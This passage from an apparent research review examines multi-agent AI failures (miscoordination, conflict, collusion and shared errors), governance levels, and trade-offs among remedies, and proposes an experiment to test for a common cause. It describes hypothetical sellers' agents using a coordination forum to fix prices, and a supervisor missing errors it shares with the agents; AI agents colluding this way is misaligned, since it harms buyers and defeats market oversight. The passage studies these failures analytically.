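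Who can act on a failure also depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance. A company that controls every agent can change their models, rewards and permissions itself. Companies that share a platform have to agree on its rules, and the open internet has no central authority. A bank can therefore replace one of its own fraud detectors, but it cannot choose its rivals' models, even if all the banks would make the same bad loan.

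Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, nevertheless propose a single framework for miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which they treat as market failures. They expect agents to negotiate licences for creative works on behalf of authors and users. Their remedy combines legal rules, technical protocols and institutions that supervise the market. A single supervisor could notice when a measure against conflict was helping a cartel. But they do not include shared errors, and a supervisor that relied on the same model as the agents might make the same mistakes.

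The opposing view is persuasive about remedies, because no change in the table clearly reduces all three failures. It is less persuasive as advice to work on each failure in isolation, because reducing one can worsen another. For example, a marketplace might give sellers' agents a forum to stop them flooding its job queue, but the agents could also use it to fix prices. If the marketplace then closes the forum, agents that hold different facts can no longer correct each other. Separate teams, each judged on one failure, could all report progress while worsening the failures that other teams are trying to reduce.

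An experiment could test the common-cause claim more directly than these comparisons between studies. Researchers would give the same groups of agents a dispute over a resource, a pricing game and a set of questions that their model tends to get wrong. They would then change one condition, such as the model mix or the channel, and repeat all three tasks. A change that reduced all three failures would be the first good candidate for a common remedy, while one that reduced conflict and shared errors but raised prices would be a trade-off to manage.
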